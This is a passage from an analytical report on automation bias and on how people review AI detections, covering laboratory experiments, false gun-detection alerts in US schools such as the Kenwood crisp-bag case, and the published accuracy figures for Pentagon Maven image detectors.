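because reversed wrong answers count equally towards both terms on the left and cancel out. For the students, 0.538 − 0.583 = 0.721 × (1 − 2x), so x is about 53%. For the volunteers, the formula gives 70%, which is probably a little too high, because the researchers' own model found that people were less likely to reverse correct answers than wrong ones. The calculation assumes that first answers were as accurate in rounds with disagreement as in the others.

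If the launcher reviewer gave in as often as the students did, the reviewer would accept 42 of the 80 false detections that they had rejected. In total, the reviewer would accept about 62 false detections and 18 true ones, and precision would be 22% instead of 46%.

The participants had reasons to defer to the robot. They rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100, and they thought the robot was better at the task than they were. They also could not check the marked picture, because it was no longer shown. That made them more like a commander with a written target file than an analyst with the image on screen. An analyst who can look again would probably defer less often.

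The robot's appearance mattered little. Volunteers reversed 68% of their answers when a humanoid robot gave a different answer, and 65% when a plain machine displayed one in a text box. The result could also apply to a label on a screen.

Participants also showed some resistance when the machine reported a target and they saw none, which is the case that matters most for false detections. In the published models, the odds that participants would reverse an "enemy" answer were about 1.6 times the odds that they would reverse a "civilian" one. For the decision to fire or withdraw, the ratio was above 2.

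### Aircraft identification by the public and by cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to examine features such as the shape of its tail and decide. In most rounds, a supposed AI or human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

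People changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. With AI advice, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The background score combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the 16% figure is based on few people. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly.

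Some changed answers were improvements, since the advice was often right. Among people who had done badly in practice rounds, the share of changes that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This rise is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps people use it well than the switching rate is.

The task was too hard for many participants to check the adviser reliably. Participants identified an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly, while guessing would have given 2.5. Following random advice does not make someone who is guessing less accurate on average. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

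Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it in an estimated 8.3% of the easier rounds, and the comparison group did so in 18.2%.

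These rates understate how often people abandoned a correct answer. There were two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted participants only when their first answer was right. The public identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were as accurate as in practice, the public gave up about 35% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets about 11%. Both figures are well below the 53% for Holbrook's students, perhaps because these participants could compare the aircraft with a guide.

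Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain why they did better. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice accuracy, age, sex and AI background. But the public sample took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after many more people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The public sample also came from nine countries. A group of American students tested in 2025 would have been a better comparison.

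The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of all rounds with AI advice, far more often than they followed wrong advice. Only about half of the recommendations were correct, so this would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten correct recommendations. The figure is probably inflated because it counts everyone who kept their answer, including people who had already given the answer that the AI recommended.

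### Telling users how reliable an aid is

If people rely on machines too much or too little, an obvious remedy is to tell them how often the machine is right. Both errors are an old problem with combat identification aids, which help soldiers avoid firing on their own side. The aids described in *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* send a microwave or laser signal towards a possible target and identify it as a friend if a signal comes back.

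A missing reply is harder to interpret. Suppose friendly soldiers' devices reply 90% of the time and enemies never reply. If 50 of 100 people in an area are friends, 50 enemies and 5 friends will give no reply. If 90 are friends, 10 enemies and 9 friends will give no reply, so a soldier who fires whenever there is no reply will fire at a friend almost half the time. The device is equally reliable in both cases, so a soldier also needs to know who is likely to be in the area. Civilians would add to the problem because they have no device to reply with.

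In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability on Infantry Friendly Fire Engagements*, twelve soldiers used a combat identification aid on a rifle, and it hardly slowed them down. Neither poorer visibility nor lower reliability of the aid had a statistically significant effect on the number of threats they missed, but with so few soldiers, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

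People respond to information about an aid, but this doesn't always make them more accurate. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009), 41 people searched for targets with advice from an imperfect aid. They were more willing to comply when it appeared to be an expert and expressed high confidence. The West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and 4.6% of the time when it was described as still being tested.

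Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be right if better-tested advisers had given better advice, but the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random, however the adviser was described. The cadets were responding sensibly to a claim that happened to be uninformative. A vendor's test figure could mislead a real analyst in the same way. To be useful, the information has to be about the system's accuracy where the analyst works, for example "about 15 in 100 of these alerts have been real".

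### Accepting false detections and ignoring true ones

Reviewers can accept a machine's mistakes or override its correct identifications. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn note that established practice favoured the automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, according to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified as civilian.

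Which error is more likely depends partly on how often the machine has been right. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Frequent false alarms cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond to alerts more slowly or stop responding.

Some of this adjustment is rational. If 90% of detections are real, a reviewer can reasonably accept a blurred picture, but if only 15% are, the picture has to be much more convincing. The habit becomes dangerous when reviewers stop looking at the pictures, or when they move to a place where the share of real detections is different.

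Alarm fatigue makes a reviewer miss more real objects without making the reviewer more selective. Suppose the launcher reviewer gets tired, dismisses every second detection without looking and checks the rest as carefully as before. The reviewer then accepts about 10 false detections and 9 true ones. Precision is still 46%, but the reviewer now misses half of the launchers that the detector found.

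The experiments on drones and aircraft provide little evidence about this problem because they lasted 10 or 12 rounds and the advice was wrong only about half the time, whereas 85% of the detector's reports in the launcher example are false. However, people can ignore advice from humans as well as machines, even without a long run of false alarms. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, by Merritt, Sinha and colleagues, participants in an X-ray screening task received advice from a supposed human and an automated aid at the same time, and they underused both.

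Time pressure can lead reviewers to accept more false detections or reject more correct ones. A reviewer without time to examine the picture has to rely on a default, which may be to trust the machine or to dismiss the alert. In the aircraft experiment, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice in the harder rounds. Those rounds allowed less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unclear.

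The result from Spain and Bliss suggests that a high displayed confidence score makes people more likely to accept a detection. This is a problem when targets are rare, because a detection scored 0.9 may then have only an 8% chance of being real. Agreement from a machine can also mislead people. Participants' confidence rose by 16 points when Holbrook's robot agreed with them, even though it did so at random.

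Letting reviewers judge the raw image before they see the machine's label should make their first judgement more independent. Holbrook and colleagues propose giving people time to deliberate before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which similar measures reduced overreliance. But their own participants also answered before the robot did, and most still changed their answers when it disagreed. The first judgement may need to affect what happens next, for example by having every disagreement sent to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the machine reported.

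Someone who has worked with a detector for a long time may not judge images independently of it, even when the images are unlabelled. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified images with help from an AI that made systematic errors. They kept making the same kind of error after the help ended, and they extended it to ambiguous images. An analyst who has approved hundreds of a detector's mistakes may likewise learn to see launchers where the detector would falsely report them.

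### When people and machines do better together

Automatic cues help soldiers detect targets, particularly at night, and soldiers also distinguish hostile from friendly targets better when those targets are cued. Kahn and colleagues report that about twenty people in a US Army corps, using the Maven system, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Maven does much more than detect objects in images, so this result is evidence about saved labour more than about false detections.

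A person working with a machine is not always more accurate than the better of the two alone. With Holbrook's random robot, the students' final answers were right in about 63% of all rounds, including those in which the robot agreed with them. That was better than the robot's 50% but worse than the 72% the students had achieved alone. The soldiers gained from their machine because it detected things they would have missed, whereas the robot's random answers gave the students no information.

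The launcher reviewer helps because the picture shows something the detector got wrong. An operator could also remove false detections by raising the detector's threshold, so a fair test of the reviewer would compare the two methods at the same recall. If a higher threshold removed 80 of the 100 false detections and lost only one real launcher, the reviewer would have added only delay. A person is more likely to help by using information the detector lacks, such as an earlier picture of the same farm.

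### How far students and volunteers can stand in for analysts

The participants in these experiments differ from trained analysts in ways that could make the results look either worse or better than analysts' results would be. Analysts have seen many more drone images than students or volunteers have, and participants who were better at the aircraft task were less inclined to change their answers. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task was not meant to resemble real military target identification. The 53% reversal rate is therefore not an estimate of how often analysts would reverse their decisions.

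On the other hand, an analyst may work a long shift under pressure from superiors, whereas the cadets spent a median of 12 minutes on a survey for a little course credit. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that system interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained users such as pilots.

What people say about their trust in machines may also be a poor guide to how much they rely on machine detections. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, no one who received a robot's advice described following it blindly, and several said that a computer could not understand morality. But someone who distrusts a computer on moral questions may still trust it to recognise a launcher, and people may not notice how much its answer has influenced them.

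A more direct test would use working analysts and their normal equipment. Supervisors could insert known false detections into the analysts' daily work, much as airport security inserts images of fictitious weapons into baggage scans, and count how many the analysts approve. They would also need to insert some real targets, because otherwise an analyst who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

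## Records of gun-detection alerts in schools and the police response

Schools that use gun-detection cameras rely on people to catch the software's mistakes before the police act on them. At Kenwood High School, reviewers cancelled a false alert within two minutes, but armed officers arrived 17 minutes later. In Florida, reviewers approved an alert triggered by a clarinet. In Tennessee, a system raised no alert before a fatal shooting. Its maker said no camera running the software had the gun in view.

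### Who checks the alerts

Omnilert and ZeroEyes both add software to a school's existing cameras. ZeroEyes uses its own analysts to check detections. In Baltimore County, Omnilert's staff check a detection first, and the school system's safety staff then decide whether to call the police.

Some police officers in the county received the alerts without waiting for that decision. When the school board approved the contract in August 2023, the superintendent said that designated police personnel would get alerts "within seconds", according to The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the students say in their complaint that the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police once Omnilert's staff approved an alert. Five people from the school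 system and ten from the police department received the Kenwood alert, according to The Banner.

ZeroEyes sends an alert only after someone validates it. In Baltimore County, the alert went out before the district's reviewers had checked it, so they could only recall it. A recall works only if everyone who received the alert sees the recall. Sending the alert before the review saves the time the review takes, about two minutes at Kenwood, which could matter a great deal if the gun is real.

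### The Kenwood alert, minute by minute

On 20 October 2025, four students were waiting outside the school for a ride home after football practice, and at least one of them was eating crisps. The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools, except the dispatch time, which IBTimes UK takes from the complaint.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it. |
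| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. Because it is after school hours, he calls the local precinct. |
| 7:21 p.m. (alleged) | The police dispatch officers. |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026. The court has not ruled on their allegations. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, summarises the complaint's account of the police response. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the students, several with guns drawn. They ordered all four students to their knees, handcuffed them, and searched them and their bags, but found no weapon.

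Accounts differ on how many students the officers searched. The principal's letter to families, quoted in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, mentions a search of one "individual". CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* also says officers searched one of the four students they detained. The complaint says they searched all four, and WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* describes body-camera footage of officers handcuffing and searching "the students". The later CBS report also places the cancellation after the search, which contradicts the school system's timeline.

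A month after the false alert, the student whose picture had triggered it was in therapy and avoided the benches where he had been sitting, his grandfather told The Banner. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, told WMAR-2 News that his clients have flashbacks, nightmares and anxiety.

### What the software responded to

According to the complaint, the software flagged the bag of crisps as a gun, whereas Maryland's Inspector General for Education attributed the alert to the student's hand movement. In Matthews's description of the inspector general's finding, the cause was a combination of the hand movements, the object's position and its reflective properties. Reflections would have come from the bag, so by this account the bag contributed to the false alert even if the software did not respond to the bag alone.

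According to the complaint, the people who cancelled the alert recognised a bag of crisps, but this doesn't show which part of the image produced the high score. Omnilert could test this by editing the bag out of the frames, leaving the hand as it was, and running the software again. If the score fell, the bag mattered, and more training pictures of shiny packets might correct the mistake. If the score stayed high, the hand was enough to trigger the alert, and Omnilert would need training pictures of people holding various ordinary objects at the same angle.

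The inspector general also investigated complaints that the software singled out students of colour, and found no bias. The Banner's explanation is that the software focuses on moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But a detector without information about race could still raise more false alarms for some students, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish against darker skin in poor light. Comparing false alerts per student between groups would test for this.

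Such a comparison would not cover how people respond to an alert. The student's grandfather doubted that the principal would have alerted the authorities if the students had been white, and the software's behaviour can't show whether he was right.

### How a cancelled alert led to an armed response

Omnilert's own reviewers made the first human error. The company told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff verified and forwarded it within seconds. Three people at the next stage correctly rejected it, so human review was still useful, but the school system's procedures failed to ensure that their decision was followed.

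According to the inspector general's report, which The Banner quotes, the principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text message. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who told her that officers had already cleared the school grounds.

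The lawsuit is more critical of the principal. She sent the resource officer a screenshot without checking that the alert was still active, according to the summary of the complaint in *Omnilert*, by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. The committee is one of the groups representing the students. Engel went further, telling WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation. Overriding it would normally mean she knew about it, but the inspector general's account says she did not. In both accounts, she passed on an alert that others had already rejected.

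Her message may have said that the object might not be a weapon. This detail comes from UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of reporting by Ars Technica. If so, the first officer responded to a report that left out this doubt and described a person "with a weapon".

The police also had information that could have stopped the response. One of the three people who cancelled the alert worked for the police department, and Engel asks why none of the ten police recipients warned the officers on their way. According to the suit, as reported by WMAR-2 News, these officers had the picture but did not review it before drawing their guns. According to Simpson's summary, they had not seen the cancellation. eSecurity Planet's *AI Misfire* reports that the police department said the officers responded "appropriately and proportionally" to the information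 they had. That defence applies better to the individual officers than to the department, which had already helped to cancel the alert.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, train senior staff and police twice a year, and replace text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The district said it would adopt the recommendations, and it retrained administrators and its police partners that November. Investigators heard that administrators had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not confirm this because nobody supplied attendance records.

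Some of the Lawyers' Committee's proposals don't rely on people remembering their training under pressure, and would work even if a principal missed a text message. The committee wants the dispatch system to log cancellations automatically and dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. At Kenwood, the alert had been cancelled 11 minutes before the principal reported it and about 15 minutes before the alleged time of dispatch, so a check at either point could have stopped the response. The committee also wants dispatchers to tell officers when a call began with an AI alert, which would give them a reason to look at the picture first. The section on law discusses whether such an alert gives the police legal grounds to stop anyone.

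### What "fewer than 1%" measures

The software searches images from 9,500 school cameras, according to the inspector general's findings reported in The Banner, though the school system puts the number at over 7,000. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Matthews gives the period as November 2023 to November 2025. He also reports that Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged. The 96% figure is somewhat uncertain because Matthews reports it second-hand and Newsweek says its staff used an AI assistant to produce the article.

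If these figures are right, about 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flags reach the school system, and fewer than 4 require a call to the police.

Some news reports treated this record as an error rate, although an alert can be correct without requiring a police response. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons, as Matthews points out, and a system could also correctly detect a resource officer's pistol when nobody needs to act. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* says that the inspector general found 99% of the alerts to be false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes a similar claim to the lawsuit.

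Suppose 1,000 alerts consist of 8 real threats, 60 replicas, 12 officers' pistols and 920 other objects. Then 99.2% of the alerts need no call to the police, but only the 920 other objects, or 92%, are false detections. The actual share of false detections could be lower, or close to 99% if replicas and officers' pistols are rare. The district could measure this share by recording what each alert showed.

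Both sides of the debate benefit from ambiguity about whether detecting a replica counts as a success. ZeroEyes told Undark that it has identified more than 1,000 "fake and real guns", a total that includes toy pistols as successes, while the 99% claim treats them as failures. It seems fair to call the detection of a good replica correct, because a camera often can't distinguish it from a real gun. But a school that wants to know how often the system finds a dangerous weapon needs separate counts of real guns and replicas.

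A false-positive rate is the share of cases without a gun that trigger an alert, so it can't be calculated from the share of alerts that are false, even if that share is exact. Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If that is right and covers all 9,500 cameras, each camera produces a false alert about once every two years on average. Because the cameras rarely film a gun, a vendor could advertise that figure and a critic could cite the 99% for the same system.

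The alert record also cannot be used to measure recall, because it omits guns that the software missed. Those guns become known only if someone finds them another way, so if a student carries a pistol past a camera and takes it home unnoticed, there is no record of it.

The district or Omnilert could, however, use the record to test the scores by taking all the alerts that scored near 90%, the figure alleged for Kenwood, and counting how many showed guns. If nearly all of them showed crisp bags, phones and umbrellas, reviewers should know that before they assess another alert with a similar score.

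### What a threshold can and cannot change

Jacobs reports that the clarinet alert put Lawton Chiles Middle School in Oviedo, Florida, into a "code red" lockdown. The principal told parents that there had been no threat, but asked them to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon. This suggests that the student had held the clarinet like a gun. If so, posture may have contributed to the misclassification, as it may have in the false alert at Kenwood, and the still picture may have looked convincing to ZeroEyes' analysts too.

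A threshold above the clarinet's score would have prevented the alert. It would also have suppressed alerts about real guns that scored no higher than the clarinet, likely including some that were small, distant or partly hidden. A clearer picture or a few seconds of earlier video might have helped the analysts more, because they could have seen the student carrying a musical instrument along a corridor.

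On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten shots within 17 seconds in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, killing one student and wounding another before he killed himself. The school's Omnilert software raised no alert. According to Futurism, the company's chief executive said that the gun was not visible because of where it and the shooter were, and denied that the software had failed to recognise it. The software gives no score to a gun it never processes, so even a threshold of zero would not have produced an alert.

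Omnilert later made a narrower claim to Undark, saying that there were cameras at the location but that the shooter did not brandish the gun in view of any "running visual gun detection". This does not make clear whether a camera without the software filmed the gun. The company now recommends turning on the software on all eligible cameras. A student who survived the shooting is suing Omnilert and the company that installed the system. Matthews reports that the student accuses Omnilert of not adequately disclosing how camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility limit the system. No court has established these claims.

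A simple formula separates the two ways of missing a gun:

share of guns detected = share that a camera running the software films × recall on those guns

If such cameras film half the guns that people draw in a school, and the software detects 90% of the guns they film, the system detects 45% of the guns drawn. Perfect software would raise this only to 50%. A vendor's recall figure from test videos measures only the share of filmed guns that the software detects, because every gun in a test video is on camera.

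The table shows what four changes might have done in the three cases.

| Change | Kenwood | Clarinet | Antioch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | Prevents the alert only if set above its score, allegedly 90% | Prevents the alert if set above the clarinet's score | No effect |
| Lower the threshold | The alert still occurs | The alert still occurs | No effect |
| Run the software on more cameras | No effect | No effect | Helps only if one of these cameras would have filmed the gun |
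| Hold alerts until the district validates them | Prevents this response, because reviewers rejected the alert | Helps only if district staff spot the analysts' mistake | No effect |

Baltimore County also used one threshold for alerts to reviewers and alerts to a principal and ten police recipients. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that it sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That justifies a low threshold for alerts that only reviewers receive, but not for alerts that also go to the principal and police, any of whom might act on them. A district could keep the low threshold for its reviewers and send everyone else only the alerts that the reviewers validate.

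Police response time limits what any of these changes can achieve. Even if a validated alert takes only a few seconds, as ZeroEyes claims, the police still have to get to the school. At Kenwood, the first officer arrived two minutes after the alleged dispatch time, which is fast, but the Antioch shooting was over in 17 seconds. An alert at the first shot might have helped people in other classrooms lock their doors and brought medical help sooner. To prevent the shooting, the software would have needed to detect the gun well before the student fired.

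### The case for the systems and the case against

Before the Baltimore County roll-out was complete, an Omnilert spokesperson told The Baltimore Sun that the company's software had found guns where they should not be "on countless occasions", from show-and-tell items to TikTok challenges, and that its information had led to one arrest. She acknowledged that the software had not yet been proven on a campus with an active shooter. A county councilman who called for a review after the Kenwood incident later said that school and police officials had shown him examples in which the system helped to "prevent bad outcomes", but the statement that quotes him does not describe any of them.

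Districts also argue that the software worked as intended even in the cases that made the news. Baltimore County's superintendent told CBS News that the program was supposed to send an alert for people to review, and that it did. This is true of the first few minutes at Kenwood. But if any alert sent to a person counts as correct operation, even frequent false alerts would not count against the software.

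The Florida district describes ZeroEyes as an effective deterrent. It pays $250,000 for the subscription but would not disclose whether the system had ever stopped a real threat, according to Jacobs. Deterrence is hard to observe because alert logs do not record students who leave guns at home for fear of the cameras. The district could still look for it by comparing how many guns staff find by other means before and after installation, ideally alongside the same counts from similar schools without the system.

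Critics argue that the money would be better spent elsewhere. Baltimore County allocates $560,000 a year to Omnilert's monitoring service alone, or about $5 per student, according to Matthews. David Riedman, who maintains a database of American school shootings, said that he had never seen one in which "there was a lack of notification", and that the Nashville money could have paid for a counsellor. His point about notification is strongest once a shooting has begun, because people can hear the shots, and weaker when a student shows a gun in a corridor an hour before. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union warns that frequent false alarms expose children to needless lockdowns and policing.

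Little independent evidence exists to settle the argument. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the detection algorithms work well scientifically, but that "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world. A 2024 paper he co-wrote found little or no empirical evidence that such systems had prevented shootings in places like schools. Shootings are rare, so this lack of evidence would be expected even if the systems worked fairly well. But claims about lives saved still rest on the vendors' word. Jacobs reports that few independent evaluations of ZeroEyes exist and that the company has published little about its accuracy or false alarms.

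The examples on both sides are also selective. Vendors choose which successes to publicise, and the press is more likely to cover a lockdown caused by a clarinet than a false alert that a reviewer quickly dismisses. The Baltimore County alerts that required the police, fewer than 1% of the total, would be more informative because they come from a complete record. If there were 5,000 alerts, fewer than 50 would have required the police. A few loaded guns among those cases would be a strong argument for the system, but neither The Banner nor Matthews reports what the police found.

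A district could collect much of the missing data without waiting for a shooting. Outside school hours, testers could carry replica guns and harmless objects such as phones, umbrellas and clarinets past a random sample of cameras, with the police informed in advance and the reviewers unaware of the timing. If the system detected 54 of 60 replicas, its estimated recall on guns in view would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 95%. Testing at places where a student might draw a gun, whether or not a camera covers them, would also include blind spots.

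Buyers can more easily demand such a test before they sign a contract, especially if they can choose among suppliers. Baltimore County received no other bids for its contract. In several states where ZeroEyes has lobbyists, lawmakers have passed purchasing rules that effectively make it the only approved vendor, according to Jacobs.

### Police video and questions in plain language

Police could also search recorded video or drone footage by asking a vision-language model whether anyone is holding a gun. The earlier tests of these models suggest that a false "yes" would be more likely in footage of a robbery or street fight, where a gun is plausible, and, with some models, when an officer writes in the prompt that a witness definitely saw one. If the model didn't draw a box around the supposed gun, a reviewer would have to search the footage for whatever had triggered the answer.

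The force could audit such a search by running its usual questions on footage that people have checked and found to contain no guns, then counting the "yes" answers. It would need to repeat the test with the wording officers use, including any witness reports they add, and with footage from its own cameras and drones. The audit should count wrong face recognition matches separately, because the software has then found a real person but misidentified them.

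## Military accuracy figures and strike investigations

Outsiders know less about the mistakes of military image detectors than about those of school gun detectors. The press has reported a few accuracy figures for US systems, mostly second-hand, and has described strikes that killed civilians. The figures suggest that military detectors have often been wrong. But in the two strikes that have raised the most questions about military AI, the vehicle or building was there, and the apparent mistake was about who was using it.

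### What Maven does with images and with other data

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began in April 2017 by training image detectors to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone video. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the programme, describes a case before it began in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot (*Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson, 2026).

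Palantir's Maven Smart System displays the detections on a digital map alongside other data. Manson puts the number of data feeds at about 179. Claude, the platform's language model, scans and summarises documents, as Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

The military's official target database, MIDB, is separate from all of these. It dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entries, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times investigation. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the database.

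| Component | Input | Output | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | Drone video, satellite pictures | Boxes or dots with a class | Spurious detection, misclassification |
| Maven Smart System | Detections and about 179 data feeds | A map with points that users can select | Wrong or outdated data shown as current |
| Claude | Documents and other text | Summaries and rankings | A false or missing statement |
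| Target database (MIDB) | Mostly manual entries | Sites and their military function | Status error |

Manson says that the language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, but do not find targets through computer vision. Reports that don't separate these components can mislead. For example, The Decoder's report that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war could give the impression that a chatbot found them by searching satellite pictures. If Manson is right, the tests of vision-language models described earlier don't measure how well Maven detects objects, nor do the accuracy figures below measure how well Claude summarises a file.

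### How the first detectors worked in the field

The Maven team sent its first detectors to a US base in Somalia in December 2017. Manson explains in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that the detectors processed each video frame separately, so a box could appear in one frame and vanish in the next. They were also "picking up everything". The flickering boxes distracted the analysts, who soon stopped using the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book (Kraus, 2026), adds that the special operators disconnected the software.

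The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work with the analysts. One question was whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a filled blob. A blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder, making a correct detection less useful to whoever had to check it. The analysts' opinion improved after a detector found someone hiding in bushes whom nobody watching the live raid had noticed. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

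These two facts are compatible. Analysts who can quickly dismiss false detections may find such a detector worthwhile if it detects an armed man everyone else has missed.

### The published accuracy figures

The most quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats. Military Times also repeats the Air Force figures that Major General Daniel Simpson gave to Defense One in 2021. The figures for Maven's first models come from Manson's book, as reported by Kraus and in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), which summarizes an Intercept article that cites the book.

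| System | Task, as reported | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Maven detectors, Somalia | Detecting objects in drone video | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First generation of Maven models | Detection in new terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Experimental Air Force system (reported 2021) | Targeting in real conditions | About 25% accurate, with 90% confidence | Military Times |
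| Maven (reported 2024) | Identifying objects | About 60% accurate, below 30% in conditions such as bad weather | Military Times |
| Human analysts (reported 2024) | Identifying objects | 84% accurate | Military Times |

The rows in the table cover different tasks and conditions, and probably use different measures, so they do not show steady progress from 10% to 60%. Manson works for Bloomberg and wrote the book, so the two figures of "below 30%" may come from the same documents or officials and should not be counted as independent.

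According to Manson, Maven's models had not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks when Russia invaded in February 2022. US personnel gathered more satellite pictures and pressed Microsoft and Amazon for better algorithms. They retrained the models overnight using the long column of tanks heading for Kyiv, after which the models began to detect objects.

This shows how quickly a military can respond to distribution shift, but pictures of a column on a road are a narrow training set. The road or the regular spacing of the vehicles could become a spurious feature.

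The Air Force result shows the largest gap between confidence and accuracy among these figures. Simpson called the system "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. That explanation may well be correct, but it would not help an operator, who sees the confidence score and not the training data. The reported figures also do not show whether the wrong answers were spurious detections or misclassifications.

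### What "accuracy" leaves out

"60% accurate" could mean several things. Suppose analysts divide a satellite picture into 10,000 patches of ground, 100 of which contain a tank.

- If 60% is the recall, the detector finds 60 of the 100 tanks. It might also report tanks in ten empty patches or in a thousand.
- If 60% is the precision, then 60 of every 100 reported tanks are real. The detector may have missed nearly all the others.
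- If testers showed the detector only pictures of known vehicles, 60% is the share that it named correctly. The other 40% are misclassifications or misses, and the test contains no information about spurious detections on empty ground.
- If 60% is the share of all patches that the detector labels correctly, the detector is useless, because software that always answers "no tank" would score 99%.

Military Times describes the 60% as the rate at which Maven "can correctly identify objects", which fits recall or the naming of known vehicles better than precision. Either way, the number of false targets can't be calculated from it unless the false-positive rate, the threshold, the classes and the share of pictures that contained a target were also published. The classes matter because telling a tank from a lorry is harder than finding any vehicle.

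The comparison with human analysts is also incomplete, because it leaves out speed. On the reported figures, Maven makes 40 mistakes for every 100 objects, two and a half times as many as the 16 made by analysts. But analysts can examine far fewer pictures. If a detector searches ten times as much ground in an hour, with ten times as many tanks on it, it will find more of them even with lower recall. It may also report many more objects that aren't there. It would be more useful to compare analysts working alone with analysts using the detector, given the same pictures and the same amount of time.

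The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, could publish better figures. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, emphasised speed at a conference in 2025, saying that Maven had helped to cut the time between sensing a target and engaging it from hours to minutes in a recent exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025). That figure doesn't show whether the faster process gives reviewers more time for difficult images or too little time to look properly at any.

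NGA has also set formal criteria for evaluating its models. According to MeriTalk, the agency has introduced a standard model card (a document that normally describes what a model is for and how it performed in tests) and accredited two models, one of them from its Maven programme. Accreditation shows that a model met NGA's criteria, but a buyer or a member of Congress would need the error rates for each sensor, region and type of weather to judge whether the criteria were strict enough. Publishing these rates for the accredited Maven model would help settle arguments about its accuracy.

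### Automatic targeting in Ukraine and at sea

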